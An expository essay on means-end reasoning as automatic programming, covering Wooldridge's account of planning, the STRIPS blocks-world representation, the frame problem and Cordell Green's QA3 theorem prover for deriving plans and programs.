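# Means-end reasoning as automatic programming: how an agent derives plans from a goal, its capabilities and a world model

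## What means-end reasoning is, and why it is called automatic programming

Means-end reasoning is the step in which an agent works out how to achieve a goal it has already chosen. It is part of practical reasoning, the reasoning that leads to action, which philosophers have discussed since Aristotle. Artificial intelligence researchers usually call it planning, and they call a program that does it a planner. In *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the slides for chapter 4 of his textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, Michael Wooldridge describes what a planner does as automatic programming.

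A robot arm works above a table with three blocks of equal size. Block A sits on block B, and B and C stand on the table. The arm's software is given a description of the goal, a single tower with A on B and B on C, but no instructions for building it. The arm can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. *Practical Reasoning Agents* (Payne, 2013), a Liverpool version of the same lecture, gives the plan the software has to find: lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. Although A starts on B, where the finished tower needs it, the arm must first take A off so that it can move B.

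AI researchers call this toy setting the blocks world, and it illustrates some basic terms. A *state* is one complete situation of the blocks and the arm; with three blocks, there are 22 states. An *action* is a single step the arm can take, such as stacking one block on another, and it changes one state into another if the circumstances allow it. A *goal* is a condition that a state either meets or doesn't. A *plan*, in the simplest case, is a sequence of actions. By Payne's definition, a plan is correct if the arm can perform each action when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal. A *planner* takes a description of the problem and returns a plan.

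### Which end, and by what means

Wooldridge divides practical reasoning into deliberation and means-end reasoning. Through deliberation, an agent decides what state of affairs to bring about and forms an intention. Through means-end reasoning, it works out a plan for achieving that intention. In his book chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge gives the example of a student about to leave university who might become an academic or go into industry. She deliberates when she weighs these options and commits to becoming an academic. She then uses means-end reasoning to work out that she should apply to PhD programmes, and to which ones. If the first university turns her down, she looks for another route to the same end.

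Theoretical reasoning, by contrast, concerns what to believe. The student reasons theoretically when she works out whether her degree is good enough for a PhD place. The answer may rule out an option or spoil a plan, but it does not by itself give her an end or a way to reach one.

The word "deliberation" may confuse readers who come from philosophy, because AI usage more or less reverses Aristotle's. Aristotle held that we deliberate about means and never about ends. On his account, we assume the end, ask what would bring it about, then ask what would bring *that* about, until we arrive at something within our power to do. This is means-end reasoning in Wooldridge's sense.

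Aristotle's regress also suggests that the line between deliberation and means-end reasoning moves as the reasoning proceeds. Once the student has decided to apply for a PhD, she intends to submit an application and has to find the means to do that. Wooldridge draws the line in different places. His textbook slides put planning in a separate function after deliberation, while his earlier chapter assigns means-end reasoning to the function that generates the agent's options. The chapter describes the whole process as filling in a hierarchy of increasingly specific intentions until the agent reaches some it can execute immediately. So "an end already settled on" is best read as one settled for the current reasoning, even if the agent doesn't want it for its own sake.

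Practical and theoretical reasoning are easier to separate in theory than in a working system. The philosopher John Pollock distinguishes practical cognition, which makes and executes plans, from epistemic cognition, which acquires the knowledge that plans require. But he argues in *Planning Agents* that an agent has to interleave the two. For example, someone planning to fly to Los Angeles has no reason to find out about flight schedules until they see that they need to buy a ticket. What they learn then shapes the rest of the plan. A simple planner avoids this interleaving because it is built on the assumption that it has every relevant fact before it starts.

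### Three descriptions in, a plan out

Wooldridge defines planning as the design of a course of action that will achieve some desired goal. A planning system takes representations of the goal or intention to achieve, the actions it can perform and the environment, and generates a plan to achieve the goal. Wooldridge's slides state, "This is automatic programming," but give no argument for it. In an earlier survey, *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) are slightly more cautious, calling planning "essentially" automatic programming.

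A program is a finite set of instructions that a machine can follow. Each instruction reduces to primitive operations that the machine can perform without further explanation, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, or copying a number from one place to another. No single primitive operation sorts a list of names or works out a payroll, so the primitives must be combined to do these tasks, and ordinarily a person has to work out the whole combination. As Wooldridge puts it in the earlier chapter, a programmer must explicitly anticipate, plan for and code every action that a computer performs.

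A specification states what a program must accomplish without stating how. For example, a specification for sorting might be "given any list of numbers, return a list of the same numbers in ascending order." One program satisfies it by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining number, and another by swapping neighbouring pairs that are in the wrong order until none remain. A person checking the output need not know which program produced it. In *program synthesis*, for which "automatic programming" is an older name, a machine writes the program from the specification.

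In the blocks example, the starting arrangement and the wanted tower together make up the specification, the arm's movements are the primitive operations, and the six steps are the program. The planner writes that program in place of a programmer. In *Practical reasoning agents*, another set of Liverpool slides, Williams explains that people describe how the world is, how blocks can move and how they want the world to be, and the system works out the moves.

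Wooldridge also compares ordinary procedures to plans. He notes that a programmer describes a procedure by the assumptions it relies on (its pre-condition) and the effect it has if they hold (its post-condition). The effect is the procedure's goal, and the procedure is "simply a plan or recipe for achieving the goal". A payroll procedure reliably reaches its goal without doing any means-end reasoning when it runs, because its author did that reasoning beforehand and the procedure stores the result. Likewise, the arm that carries out the six steps need not reason. If planning is automatic programming, then the planner automates the author's part of the work. *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990) divides the work in the same way. The planner describes a set of actions that should reach the goal, and ideally a robot or some other device then follows it.

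The comparison between means-end reasoning and automatic programming is older than the textbook. In 1969 Cordell Green used one program, QA3, both to solve the kind of problems a robot faces and to write simple computer programs (*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*).

### Constructing options and choosing among them

Wooldridge takes his definition of practical reasoning from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes it as weighing conflicting considerations for and against competing options. That description suits deliberation but fits the robot arm rather badly, because the arm starts with a goal and a repertoire of movements but no competing options to weigh. The difficulty is finding even one course of action that works.

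Decision theory is the usual account of how to weigh options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* mentions a view on which decision theory just is a theory of what means to take to one's ends, given one's beliefs about how likely the various means are to succeed. This presupposes that the means have already been identified. In a textbook decision problem the options are given and the agent uses the theory to rank them, whereas means-end reasoning has to produce an option to be ranked.

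The number of possible sequences shows how much work that is. With block names filled in for actions like "stack this on that", the arm has 18 different actions, so there are 18⁶, or about 34 million, sequences of six. If A starts on B, the arm can carry out 142 of these. Only one of the 142 ends with A on B on C, and no shorter sequence reaches that arrangement.

In principle, a decision theorist can treat planning as choice from a very long list of options, because the eighteen actions define every possible sequence. Planning and choice then have the same standard for a right answer. For three blocks, a computer could write the list out. But the list grows eighteenfold with each further step, and by a larger factor when there are more blocks, and an agent cannot rank options that it has no time to generate. The agent therefore still needs a planner to find a right answer.

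The two kinds of reasoning are compatible. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) require a rational agent to do both, with each able to affect the other. According to Pollock, human planners compare finished plans much as decision theory would. They discount the value of each plan's goals by the chance of failure, subtract the expected drawbacks of carrying it out, and compare the results. He later qualified this in *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents*, where he maintains that an agent should select actions indirectly, by selecting plans that prescribe them, but that it cannot simply rank plans by expected value or realistically aim for the best one.

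The distinction matters in practice because many systems that look like planners choose from a list of predefined plans. According to the survey *Planning in BDI agents* (belief, desire and intention), widely used languages for programming agents have the agent carry out such plans, on the assumption that completing a plan achieves its goal. Other systems can build a plan from scratch. Although Williams talks about letting the system figure out the moves, his example is of the predefined sort. The programmer has supplied recipes for stacking the whole tower from the bottom up, for clearing a block and for moving one. The system matches these recipes to the current situation, and so takes the top block off before stacking the one underneath. This saves the programmer work, but a person has already done most of the means-end reasoning, so it would be a stretch to call what remains automatic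 programming.

Even a planner that constructs its plans addresses a narrower question than people usually have. Hitchcock, in *Instrumental Rationality*, lists what full reasoning from an end to a means should establish: that the means would contribute to the goal, that the goal is achievable, that the means is permissible, that no alternative is preferable and that the side effects do not outweigh the benefits. A correct plan in Payne's sense establishes the first two. The planner accounts for the other three only if somebody has written them into one of its three inputs.

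People still have to supply those inputs in Wooldridge's scheme, and a misprint in his slides shows how much the resulting plan depends on them. He describes each action by the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it makes false and the facts it makes true. For putting a block down, the slides list "the arm is holding the block" among the facts that become true, instead of "the block is on the table", as in Payne's version. After putting A down, a planner using the misprinted description would treat the arm as both empty and still holding A. It could then have the arm pick up B, stack B on C and place A on top without picking A up again. This plan is correct by the definition given above and one step shorter than Payne's, but no real arm could carry it out.

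## The three inputs: a goal, a set of capabilities and a model of the world

A planner can miss a misprint like that one because it tests a plan only against its descriptions, not against the actual blocks.

In *Practical Reasoning Agents*, a planning problem consists of a set B₀ of beliefs about the starting situation, a set Ac of actions, and a goal i. Beliefs and goals consist of simple statements of fact. On(C,A) means that block C is on block A, OnTable(B) that B stands on the table, Clear(B) that nothing is on B, Holding(B) that the arm is holding B, and ArmEmpty that it is holding nothing. Each action α has its preconditions P(α), a *delete list* D(α) of the facts it makes false and an *add list* A(α) of the facts it makes true. The arm has four kinds of action, in which x and y stand for blocks:

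| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup(x) from the table | Clear(x), OnTable(x), ArmEmpty | OnTable(x), ArmEmpty | Holding(x) |
| PutDown(x) on the table | Holding(x) | Holding(x) | OnTable(x), ArmEmpty, Clear(x) |
| Stack(x,y) | Clear(y), Holding(x) | Clear(y), Holding(x) | ArmEmpty, On(x,y) |
| Unstack(x,y) | On(x,y), Clear(x), ArmEmpty | On(x,y), ArmEmpty | Holding(x), Clear(y) |

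This is the STRIPS representation, named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed that planning program around 1970 for a mobile robot called Shakey.

Given a plan (α₁, …, αₙ), the planner works out the situation after step j by crossing out the facts on the action's delete list and writing in those on its add list:

Bⱼ = (Bⱼ₋₁ \ D(αⱼ)) ∪ A(αⱼ)

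All other facts carry over. The plan is *acceptable* if the preconditions of every action follow from the beliefs just before it: Bⱼ₋₁ ⊨ P(αⱼ) for every j from 1 to n. Here ⊨ means "entails", so a precondition need not be listed among the beliefs if it follows from them. The plan is *correct* if it is acceptable and the final beliefs also entail the goal: Bₙ ⊨ i.

The delete and add lists describe the agent's capabilities and also form half of the world model, because the planner has no other record of how the world changes.

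### One plan, fact by fact

An exam question in *Practical Reasoning Agents* starts with C on A and with B alone on the table. The goal is to have B on C, with A and C on the table, A and B clear and the arm empty. A correct plan takes four steps:

| Step | Deletes | Adds | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | On(C,A), OnTable(A), OnTable(B), Clear(B), Clear(C), ArmEmpty |
| Unstack(C,A) | On(C,A), ArmEmpty | Holding(C), Clear(A) | OnTable(A), OnTable(B), Clear(A), Clear(B), Clear(C), Holding(C) |
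| PutDown(C) | Holding(C) | OnTable(C), ArmEmpty, Clear(C) | OnTable(A), OnTable(B), OnTable(C), Clear(A), Clear(B), Clear(C), ArmEmpty |
| Pickup(B) | OnTable(B), ArmEmpty | Holding(B) | OnTable(A), OnTable(C), Clear(A), Clear(B), Clear(C), Holding(B) |
| Stack(B,C) | Clear(C), Holding(B) | ArmEmpty, On(B,C) | OnTable(A), OnTable(C), On(B,C), Clear(A), Clear(B), ArmEmpty |

Each action's preconditions appear in the row above it. Unstack(C,A), for example, needs C to be on A, C to be clear and the arm to be empty, and all three facts are in B₀. The last row contains exactly the six facts of the goal, so the plan is correct.

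Half of the plan is needed only because the goal asks for C to be on the table. If the goal were only On(B,C), the arm could leave C where it is, pick up B and stack it on C. This two-step plan makes a tower of all three blocks and is just as correct by the definition.

### A missing entry

Suppose the description of Stack omits Clear(y) from its delete list. The four-step plan still works, but the final beliefs include both On(B,C) and Clear(C). The planner can then add Pickup(A) and Stack(A,C), whose preconditions all hold, and the beliefs will include both On(B,C) and On(A,C). According to this description, the six-step plan achieves the goal "A on C and B on C", even though the blocks are of equal size and A and B would have to occupy the same place. With the full description of Stack, no plan reaches that goal, because once a block is on C, Clear(C) stays false until the arm lifts the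 block off.

The mistake is easy to make because the beliefs record the same fact twice. C is clear exactly when no block is on it, so the designer has to keep the Clear facts consistent with the On facts by hand. McCarthy (1985), in *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, credits the logician Vladimir Lifschitz with the more general observation that adding a true statement to the beliefs of a working STRIPS system can do harm. The statement stays there after it becomes false unless some action deletes it.

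McCarthy's own blocks world avoids the problem because it doesn't store whether a block is clear as a separate fact, which could become outdated. It has one kind of fact, on(x,y), and one kind of action, moving x onto y. A block is clear if the database lists nothing on top of it. McCarthy also requires x and y to be different, which the table above does not. After Pickup(B), the beliefs contain both Clear(B) and Holding(B), the preconditions of Stack(B,B), so a program that followed the table literally could stack B on itself.

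Lifschitz proved in 1987 that such results can't occur if, roughly, the initial beliefs are true and every action behaves as described. This means that whenever an action's preconditions hold, the agent can perform it, the facts on its add list come true, and any other belief that it makes false is on its delete list. The beliefs at the end of any acceptable plan are then true as well. The faulty Stack doesn't meet the delete-list condition, since it makes Clear(C) false without deleting it. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a machine-checked proof of the theorem for problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. PDDL is the standard language for such descriptions, so people can give the same problem to different planners. A PDDL description has one part for the kinds of fact and action and another for the objects, the starting state and the goal.

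The theorem guarantees a plan only if the descriptions fit the world, and each of the three inputs can fail to fit it in a different way.

### Goals to reach, conditions to keep, and numbers to maximise

The condition Bₙ ⊨ i constrains only the final beliefs. In the three-block problem of the previous section, A starts on B and must end on B, with B on C. Suppose A must also never touch the table. A is off the table at the start and at the end, so the six-step plan passes a test of the final state even though its second step puts A on the table. A condition m that must be maintained has to hold at the start and after every step, so Bⱼ ⊨ m for every j from 0 to n. The problem then has no solution, because the arm must put A down before it can move B, and if it puts A on C, B cannot go there.

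A designer can sometimes express a condition to maintain as one to reach. To keep A off the table, for example, the designer can include a fact KeptOffTable(A) in both the starting beliefs and the goal. PutDown(A) deletes this fact and no action adds it, so the final beliefs contain it only if the arm never put A down. Geib (1992), in *Intentions in Means-End Planning*, instead treats "don't break objects" as an intention that the agent holds throughout and that rules out some ways of achieving its goals.

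If nothing changes unless the agent acts, the agent can maintain any condition that already holds with an empty plan. Maintenance takes work only if something else can change the world. If a child may knock the tower over, no sequence of actions fixed in advance can keep it up. The agent has to watch the tower and rebuild it when it falls, for as long as anyone wants it to stand.

A goal also divides outcomes into only two classes, so a plan that achieves five of a goal's six facts is as incorrect as one that achieves none. A *utility function* gives every outcome a number for how good it is. A goal is the special case in which the number is 1 if the final state meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The extra information matters most when the agent can't be sure what its actions will do. Suppose one plan finishes a three-block tower with probability 0.6 and otherwise drops a block on the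 floor, while another is certain to build a two-block tower. If the full tower has a utility of 1, the dropped block 0 and the smaller tower 0.5, the risky plan has the higher expected utility, 0.6 against 0.5. If the smaller tower has a utility of 0.7, the safe plan is better, but a planner whose goal is a three-block tower would still reject it.

*Practical Reasoning Agents* introduces expected utility at the deliberation stage, where an ideal agent would choose the intention that maximises it. The planner then receives the chosen intention without the expected utilities. If the agent chose the tower because it was worth slightly more than a tidy table, and the shortest plan for the tower turns out to have forty steps, the planner cannot determine from its inputs that tidying would now be the better choice.

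*Reward* is a number that an agent receives at each step as it acts. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, often with later rewards counting for less. The total is also a kind of utility function, but it scores the whole history, not only the final state. For example, if the arm receives 1 point for every moment that B is on C, it does best to stack B on C quickly and leave it there, but if it receives 1 point each time it stacks B on C, it does best to take B off and put it back repeatedly. A learning agent may also have to find out by acting what earns points, whereas a planner is given its goal before it acts.

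### What an agent can do and what its description says

If a list of capabilities overstates what the agent can do, it leads to plans that fail when the agent tries them. Errors are harder to notice when the list understates what the agent can do, because the planner either returns a needlessly long plan or reports that there is none.

Geib gives an example of a capability description that claims too little. Block B is on block A, and someone asks for A. Most planning systems would first move B to the table, because their description of picking up a block requires that nothing be on top of it. A person might do the same, but might also lift both blocks together or pull A out from under B. Which of these is acceptable depends on what else the person wants. For example, pulling A out is a bad idea if B might break.

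He also asks what a precondition is supposed to guarantee. Following the AI researcher Martha Pollack, he separates the conditions under which a movement has the described result from the conditions under which the agent is physically able to make the movement, which such lists mix together. Most of the systems he reviews state only the first kind and assume that the agent can always perform its actions. ABSTRIPS, a descendant of STRIPS, is an exception, since its description of pushing a box requires the box to be pushable.

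The right preconditions for an action also depend on its purpose. Suppose an agent unstacks X from Y and puts X on the table only to clear Y. Y is clear as soon as the agent lifts X, so the action doesn't need a precondition to ensure that the agent can also put X down. Geib concludes that planners should do without preconditions altogether. He proposes replacing them with an explicit record of the agent's intentions, reasoning about what an action would do in the current situation, and good ways of recovering from failure.

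The examples do show that one fixed list can't suit every purpose. But an agent without preconditions has to predict whether it can safely lift A with B on top, which requires knowing about weight, grip and balance. The condition "Clear(A)" is crude, but checking it takes almost no work.

The people who built STRIPS knew that describing an action is different from being able to perform it. In Nilsson and Fikes's account for Raphael's *Research and Applications* (1970), an *operator* is a description that the planner applies to its model of the world, and a *routine* is the program that moves the robot. The planner handles only operators, much as a programmer can use a library of functions from its documentation without seeing the code. A language model given a catalogue of tools also works from descriptions alone.

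The documentation of Shakey's actions could only be approximate. Green, who worked on the robot, explains why nobody could predict exactly where a pushed object would end up. The robot had a bumper and no arm, so objects slipped. The floor was uneven, the objects' weight distribution was unknown, and the robot could feel only whether its bumper was still touching the object. Green's solution was to keep the description simple and have the robot correct for errors afterwards. After a push, the robot would back up, look where the object was, and make a new plan if it was in the wrong place.

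Green also considers how much a description of a capability should contain. In his example, the robot has to get onto a platform and push a box, and there is a ramp nearby. The robot could be given a special rule that if the top of a ramp is against the platform and the robot is at the bottom, climbing the ramp takes it to the top. This rule gives a quick solution but applies only to ramps. The more general alternative, Green writes, is to give the robot "a description of its own capabilities", together with a translation of that description into the basic terms of its world model. In his sketch, the robot can travel over any solid rectangular surface that is wider than the robot and less steep than a certain limit, with enough free space above it for the robot's height. From this and a rule for joining paths, the planner can infer that a ramp would work. It might even infer that the robot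 could make a ramp by pushing over an object that is standing on end.

The general description is slower to use, and Green warns that it may force the program to rederive a good deal of mathematics or physics to solve a simple problem. Geib's proposal has much the same drawback. The special rule and the precondition "Clear(A)" both store a conclusion that someone has already reached about what the agent can do, and this saves the agent time as long as that person anticipated its situation.

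### What an action leaves unchanged

The third step of the worked plan, Pickup(B), requires B to be on the table. No earlier step mentions B, so the planner relies on a fact from B₀, which still holds only because neither of the first two actions deleted it.

In ordinary logic, we have to state what an action leaves unchanged, even when it seems obvious. Suppose the descriptions of actions are axioms, as in Green's system, and a program derives the consequences. One axiom states that after the arm unstacks C from A, it is holding C and A is clear. Nothing about B follows from that axiom, not even that B is still there, so the program can't prove that Pickup(B) is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object that someone paints blue and then moves into the garden. The axioms for painting and moving imply that the object is in the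 garden, but not that it is still blue.

The obvious remedy is to add *frame axioms*, which state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, moving an object does not change its colour. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly M × N axioms, since most actions leave most properties unchanged. Even the tiny blocks world has 18 actions and 16 possible facts, which makes 288 pairs. The delete and add lists cover 69 of them, and the other 219 need frame axioms such as "stacking A on B leaves C on the table". One axiom with variables can cover many of these cases, but the program still has to prove at each step that the facts it needs still hold. The *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969, is the problem of describing what actions do without having to state everything they leave unchanged.

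Raphael estimates the size of the problem for a simple robot. Suppose its world model holds 1,000 facts, about six actions are worth considering in any situation, and a typical task takes four actions. The planner may have to consider about 1,000 hypothetical situations, and storing all 1,000 facts for each one would be impractical. If an action changes only about three facts, storing just the changes is practical, as long as the program can keep track of which original facts still hold.

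STRIPS does this by adopting the convention that an action's description names only what the action changes, and everything else stays the same. In the update formula above, the unchanged facts are the part of Bⱼ₋₁ that remains after the deletions. STRIPS also does the updating outside the logic. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, still answers questions about a single situation, such as whether an action's preconditions hold, but a separate procedure deletes and adds facts to produce the next situation. STRIPS needs no frame axioms because it doesn't have to prove that a fact still holds after an action.

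The convention works only if the lists are complete, and indirect effects make that hard. Raphael describes a robot that can push a box, B1, with another box, B2, on top of it. If the beliefs include B1's position and the fact that B2 is on B1, someone may work out B2's position and add it as a further fact. Pushing B1 makes that fact false, but a description of the push would probably not mention B2's position. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with such cases by choosing a set of basic facts and storing with each derived fact the basic facts it depends on. If an action deletes one of those basic facts, the derived fact is deleted too. In the blocks world, Clear is a derived fact without this protection, which is why a single missing entry does so much damage.

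Writing frame axioms does not prevent this kind of mistake. Under Green's axiom for pushing, every object except the one the robot pushes stays where it is. Green points out that this is false whenever the pushed object runs into another one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have more or less solved the technical problem by finding ways to state the rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor asked a broader question, still in dispute, about how an agent that knows a great deal could tell which of its beliefs an action affects. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard has to change its belief about where the cup is. If a spoon was in the cup, it has to change that belief too, but it can hardly check everything it knows for such cases. Fodor also noticed that the rule depends on the choice of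 words. He defines a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so switching off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. A STRIPS planner faces neither difficulty, because a person has already chosen its vocabulary and decided which facts each action affects.

### What the model leaves out

*Practical Reasoning Agents* uses the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything missing from the agent's beliefs counts as false. Six facts can therefore describe a whole situation, without others to say that B is not on A or that the arm is not holding C.

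How much the planner relies on the assumption depends on which facts describe the world. The four actions in the table above have only positive preconditions, such as Clear(B), so the planner never has to infer anything from a fact's absence. In McCarthy's version, a block counts as clear if the database lists nothing on top of it. That removes the missing-entry problem, but if a fourth block is on B and nobody has recorded it, McCarthy's planner will treat B as clear. The same oversight does no harm with the four actions in the table, as long as nobody has entered Clear(B).

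The closed-world assumption also treats not knowing whether something is true as knowing that it is false. Green describes a robot that wants to get from a to c. It knows how to get to b but knows no path from there to c. Under the assumption, no such path exists and the task is impossible. Green does not make the assumption, and includes asking for directions at b among the robot's actions. The planner can then return a plan to go to b, ask, and follow whatever path the answer gives. An axiom still has to state that asking for directions does not move the robot.

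These models describe only part of the agent. Holding and ArmEmpty describe its hand, and Green's database included facts about the robot. But Ac doesn't include thinking as an action, and beliefs change only through actions, so in the model planning takes no time and changes nothing. *Practical Reasoning Agents* points out that deliberation and means-end reasoning actually both take time, and that the world may change before they finish. The plan may then be right for a situation that no longer exists. The planner also can't weigh another minute of thought against acting now. Since no fact describes the computer it runs on, none of its plans can aim to protect or change that computer.

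In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) count an understanding of its own goals and mental processes as part of an intelligent system's model of the world. They want the system to be able to tell, among other things, whether it can work out how to do something or must get the information from elsewhere. In the same year, Green reported that he had written a logical description of his theorem prover's problem-solving strategy. A program with such a description could in principle reason about its strategy and modify it, but Green judged that such problems were well beyond what his program could handle.

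## Plans derived as proofs, by the method that also derives programs

Green built QA3 to answer questions from a store of facts, and he found a way to phrase a request for a plan as a question. In *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (1969), Green represents facts as axioms and questions as theorems to prove. If QA3 finds a proof, it can extract the answer from the proof.

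### How a proof yields an answer

Suppose QA3 has the facts that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal, and someone asks who is an animal. The theorem to prove is that some y is an animal. An ordinary proof might show only that an animal exists, but the person asking wants a name.

QA3 uses a proof method called *resolution*. It takes two either-or statements, one containing a claim and the other its denial, removes the claim and the denial, and joins what is left. For example, from "it is raining or the match is on" and "it is not raining or the ground is wet", it follows that the match is on or the ground is wet. If the statements contain variables, the program first looks for values that make the claim and the denial match, which is how it can apply a rule about every man to Smith.

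To prove a theorem by resolution, the program adds the theorem's denial to the facts, then repeatedly combines pairs of statements, cancelling a claim in one against its denial in the other. If it reaches an empty statement, the theorem's denial contradicts the facts, so the theorem follows from them.

Green's addition is the *answer literal*. In the example, the denial of the theorem is "y is not an animal", for any y. QA3 extends this to "y is not an animal, or y is an answer". It never cancels the added part, but when it fills in a value for y, it does so there too. The rule about men amounts to "x is not a man, or x is an animal". Cancelling "animal" leaves "x is not a man, or x is an answer". Cancelling this against "Smith is a man" leaves "Smith is an answer". An ordinary resolution proof would have ended here with the empty statement.

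### Looking for a state

To ask for a plan, Green gives every fact that can change an extra argument for the state in which it holds. At(object, b, s₁) means that the object is at place b in state s₁. An action is a function from states to states, so push(object, b, c, s) stands for the state that results from pushing the object from b to c in state s. Three axioms describe a small problem:

- At(object, b, s₁).
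- For every state s, if At(object, b, s), then At(object, c, push(object, b, c, s)).
- For every state s, if At(object, c, s), then At(object, d, push(object, c, d, s)).

The first axiom gives the starting situation and the other two describe capabilities. The goal is to have the object at d, so QA3 has to determine whether there is a state s such that At(object, d, s). The axioms name only the starting state directly and refer to any other state by the actions that lead to it, so identifying a suitable state means giving a plan.

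The proof combines the denial of the theorem with the three axioms, taken in reverse order:

| Combined with | What remains to cancel | Answer literal |
|---|---|---|
| (the denial itself) | not At(object, d, s) | s |
| Push from c to d | not At(object, c, s) | push(object, c, d, s) |
| Push from b to c | not At(object, b, s) | push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s)) |
| Starting position | nothing | push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁)) |

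A computer evaluates nested functions from the inside out, so the robot pushes the object from b to c and then from c to d. The middle column shows what the planner still has to bring about. The object must be at c before the robot can push it to d, and at b before the robot can push it to c. It is already at b. This is Aristotle's regress from the end to something within our power. Green points out that the backward order comes from the way QA3 searches for proofs. Another search strategy could fill in the actions in a different order and still give a correct answer.

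QA3 solved a slightly harder problem in the same way. A monkey in a room with a box wants bananas that hang out of reach. QA3 used eight axioms to derive a plan in which the monkey moves the box under the bananas, climbs onto it and reaches for them. The plan does not include walking to the box. Green's axioms don't include the monkey's starting position, and his description of moving the box does not require the monkey to be next to it. He admits in a footnote that the axioms are unrealistic.

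Green claims that programs written by this method have no errors, because each comes with a proof of correctness. But the proof depends on the axioms being accurate, so a plan can be proved correct and still fail, as the monkey's would if it were standing across the room.

### Answers with "or" in them

Suppose a robot at a can take action i, which will lead to either b or c, but nobody knows which. Action j leads from b to the goal d, and action k leads from c to d. The robot can certainly reach d, and QA3 can prove it. But the proof ends with two answer literals: the state that results from i and then j, or the state that results from i and then k. This is true but useless as a plan, because it doesn't specify whether to take j or k after i.

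The robot needs a test, so Green adds a function that gives the robot's location in any state and a *select* function that returns one of two results depending on whether two things are equal. With axioms for both functions, QA3 can derive a plan to take action i, then take j if the robot is at b and k otherwise. The new axioms allow this answer but don't rule out the old one, so Green also has the prover reject any statement that contains two different answers.

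He noticed, too, that the proof of the either-or answer already contains the right test. Just before the two answers come together, QA3 has derived these statements:

- The robot is not at b in state s′, or taking j in s′ is an answer.
- The robot is not at a in state s, or it is at b after i, or taking k after i is an answer.

QA3 combines them by cancelling the claim that the robot is at b. If that claim is true, j is the right action by the first statement, and if it is false, k is the right action by the second, so the robot should test whether it is at b. Green turned this into a rule of thumb for the search, which is that the prover should bring in the axioms for conditionals when it is about to produce a statement with two answers. The logic does not determine whether a robot can carry out the test.

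In the notation used so far, a plan appears only as part of the name of a final state. Green also gives a second notation that separates the plan from the state. Here f(x, s) is the state that results from carrying out x in state s, and g(i, j) is the action of doing i and then j. The conditional plan becomes g(i, select(…)), which doesn't mention the starting state. This lets us ask about a single plan and many starting states, which is awkward in the first notation.

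### Four questions about one relation

The programs that QA3 wrote were in LISP, the language in which QA3 itself was written. Green kept to a part of LISP in which a program is simply a function: it takes an input, returns an output and changes nothing else. To specify a program, a person defines a relation R(x, y) that holds when y is a correct output for input x. Green remarks that it is often much easier to define such a test than to write the program that passes it. Once R is defined, the same prover can answer four kinds of question:

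| Task | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Does R(a, b) hold for this input a and this output b? | Yes or no |
| Simulation | For this input a, is there an x such that R(a, x)? | Yes, with the output; or no |
| Verifying | Does R(x, g(x)) hold for every x, where g is a program that somebody has written? | Yes; or no, with an input on which g fails |
| Program writing | For every x, is there a y such that R(x, y)? | Yes, with a program that computes y from x; or no, with an input that has no correct output |

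To get a program from the last question, QA3 first assumes its denial, that some input has no correct output. It gives this input a new name and assumes nothing else about it. If QA3 can still construct a correct output, the construction must use only operations that work on any input. Replacing the new name with the variable x turns the construction into a program.

Green's small example takes a pair of different numbers and returns them with the smaller one first. QA3 found this program:

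if first(x) < second(x), then x; otherwise pair(second(x), first(x))

It needed six axioms. Two concern the members of a newly built pair, two define the conditional, one connects LISP's comparison of numbers with the relation "less than", and one defines R. The example is a rather weak demonstration of program writing, since the definition of R already distinguishes the two cases. Under that definition, y equals x if x is in order, and otherwise y is x with its members swapped. QA3 had to turn this description into instructions, but the idea of comparing the numbers and swapping them was already in the definition.

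Green also calls the robot's two pushes a program, but of his four questions, simulation is the closest to the one that produced them. One gives the system a single starting state and asks for something that stands in the right relation to it, much as one might give QA3 the pair (2, 1) and ask for the ordered version. To match program writing, one would ask whether *every* starting state has a plan that reaches the goal.

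### What QA3 found when it wrote a sorting program

A program that sorts lists of any length is a better test, because its specification (the same numbers, in increasing order) contains no hint of a method.

No fixed sequence of comparisons will sort a list of unknown length, so the program has to repeat some operation. In the kind of LISP that Green used, it does this by *recursion*, calling itself on a smaller input. Proving that a recursive program is correct normally requires *induction*. For example, if a program sorts the empty list, and if it sorts any longer list provided that it sorts that list without its first element, then it sorts every finite list. Resolution has no built-in induction rule, so the user has to formulate a suitable induction axiom for each recursive function, which Green regrets.

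For program writing, he put the necessary information into the question itself. The question names the new function "sort" and gives it one argument. It also states the inductive hypothesis, that sort works on the list without its first element, and asks for an output that is correct for the whole list.

Green supplied another ready-made function, *merge*, which inserts a number in its proper place in a sorted list. An axiom states that it does this correctly, so QA3 could use merge without working out how to write it.

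Even with this help, QA3 failed to write the program in a reasonable time, although Green found a proof by hand. His printed question also mistakenly requires a single y to be a sorted version of both the empty list and x, which is impossible if x has any elements and the rest of x has been sorted correctly.

QA3 succeeded after Green reformulated the problem, following a suggestion by Robert Yates, who programmed QA3 with him. The new question treats the empty list as a separate case. The new axioms leave out the detailed definitions of "sorted" and "has the same elements" and state only what the proof needs:

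- One list is a sorted version of another if it is sorted and has the same elements.
- Merging a number into a sorted list gives a sorted list.
- If two lists have the same elements and the second is sorted, then putting a number at the front of the first and merging it into the second gives two lists that again have the same elements.
- The empty list is its own sorted version.
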